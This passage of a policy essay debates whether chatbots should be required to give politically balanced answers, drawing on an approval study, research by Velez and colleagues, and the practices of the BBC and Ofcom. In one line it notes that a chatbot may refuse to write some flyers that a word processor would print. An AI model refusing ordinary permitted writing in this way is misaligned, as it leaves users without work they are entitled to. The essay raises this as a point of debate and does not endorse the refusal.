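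Much of this argument is right, and it is a good reason not to license chatbots and to let people have one-sided essays when they ask for them. But users can ask for the other side only if they notice it is missing. In the approval study, people rated an answer that argued only their own side about as fair as a balanced one, which would have left many of them with little reason to ask. The comparison with a word processor also fails, because a word processor will print a flyer against any king, while a chatbot may refuse to write some of them.

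Reviewers can also use the broadcasters' methods without extending broadcasting law to chatbots. Anthropic and OpenAI already promise even-handed chatbots, and American agencies must now buy models on similar terms. Somebody has to check whether those promises are kept. Reviewers could consult subject experts, as the BBC does, or publish their reasoning, as Ofcom does, without gaining any power over what a chatbot may write.

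The objection that balanced defaults do no good is harder to answer. Velez and colleagues measured changes of opinion, not whether a balanced chatbot taught people more about the other side's arguments. Researchers could randomly assign people to use a balanced or a one-sided chatbot for several months, then ask them to explain the view they reject. If both groups did equally well, the case for requiring balance would be much weaker.
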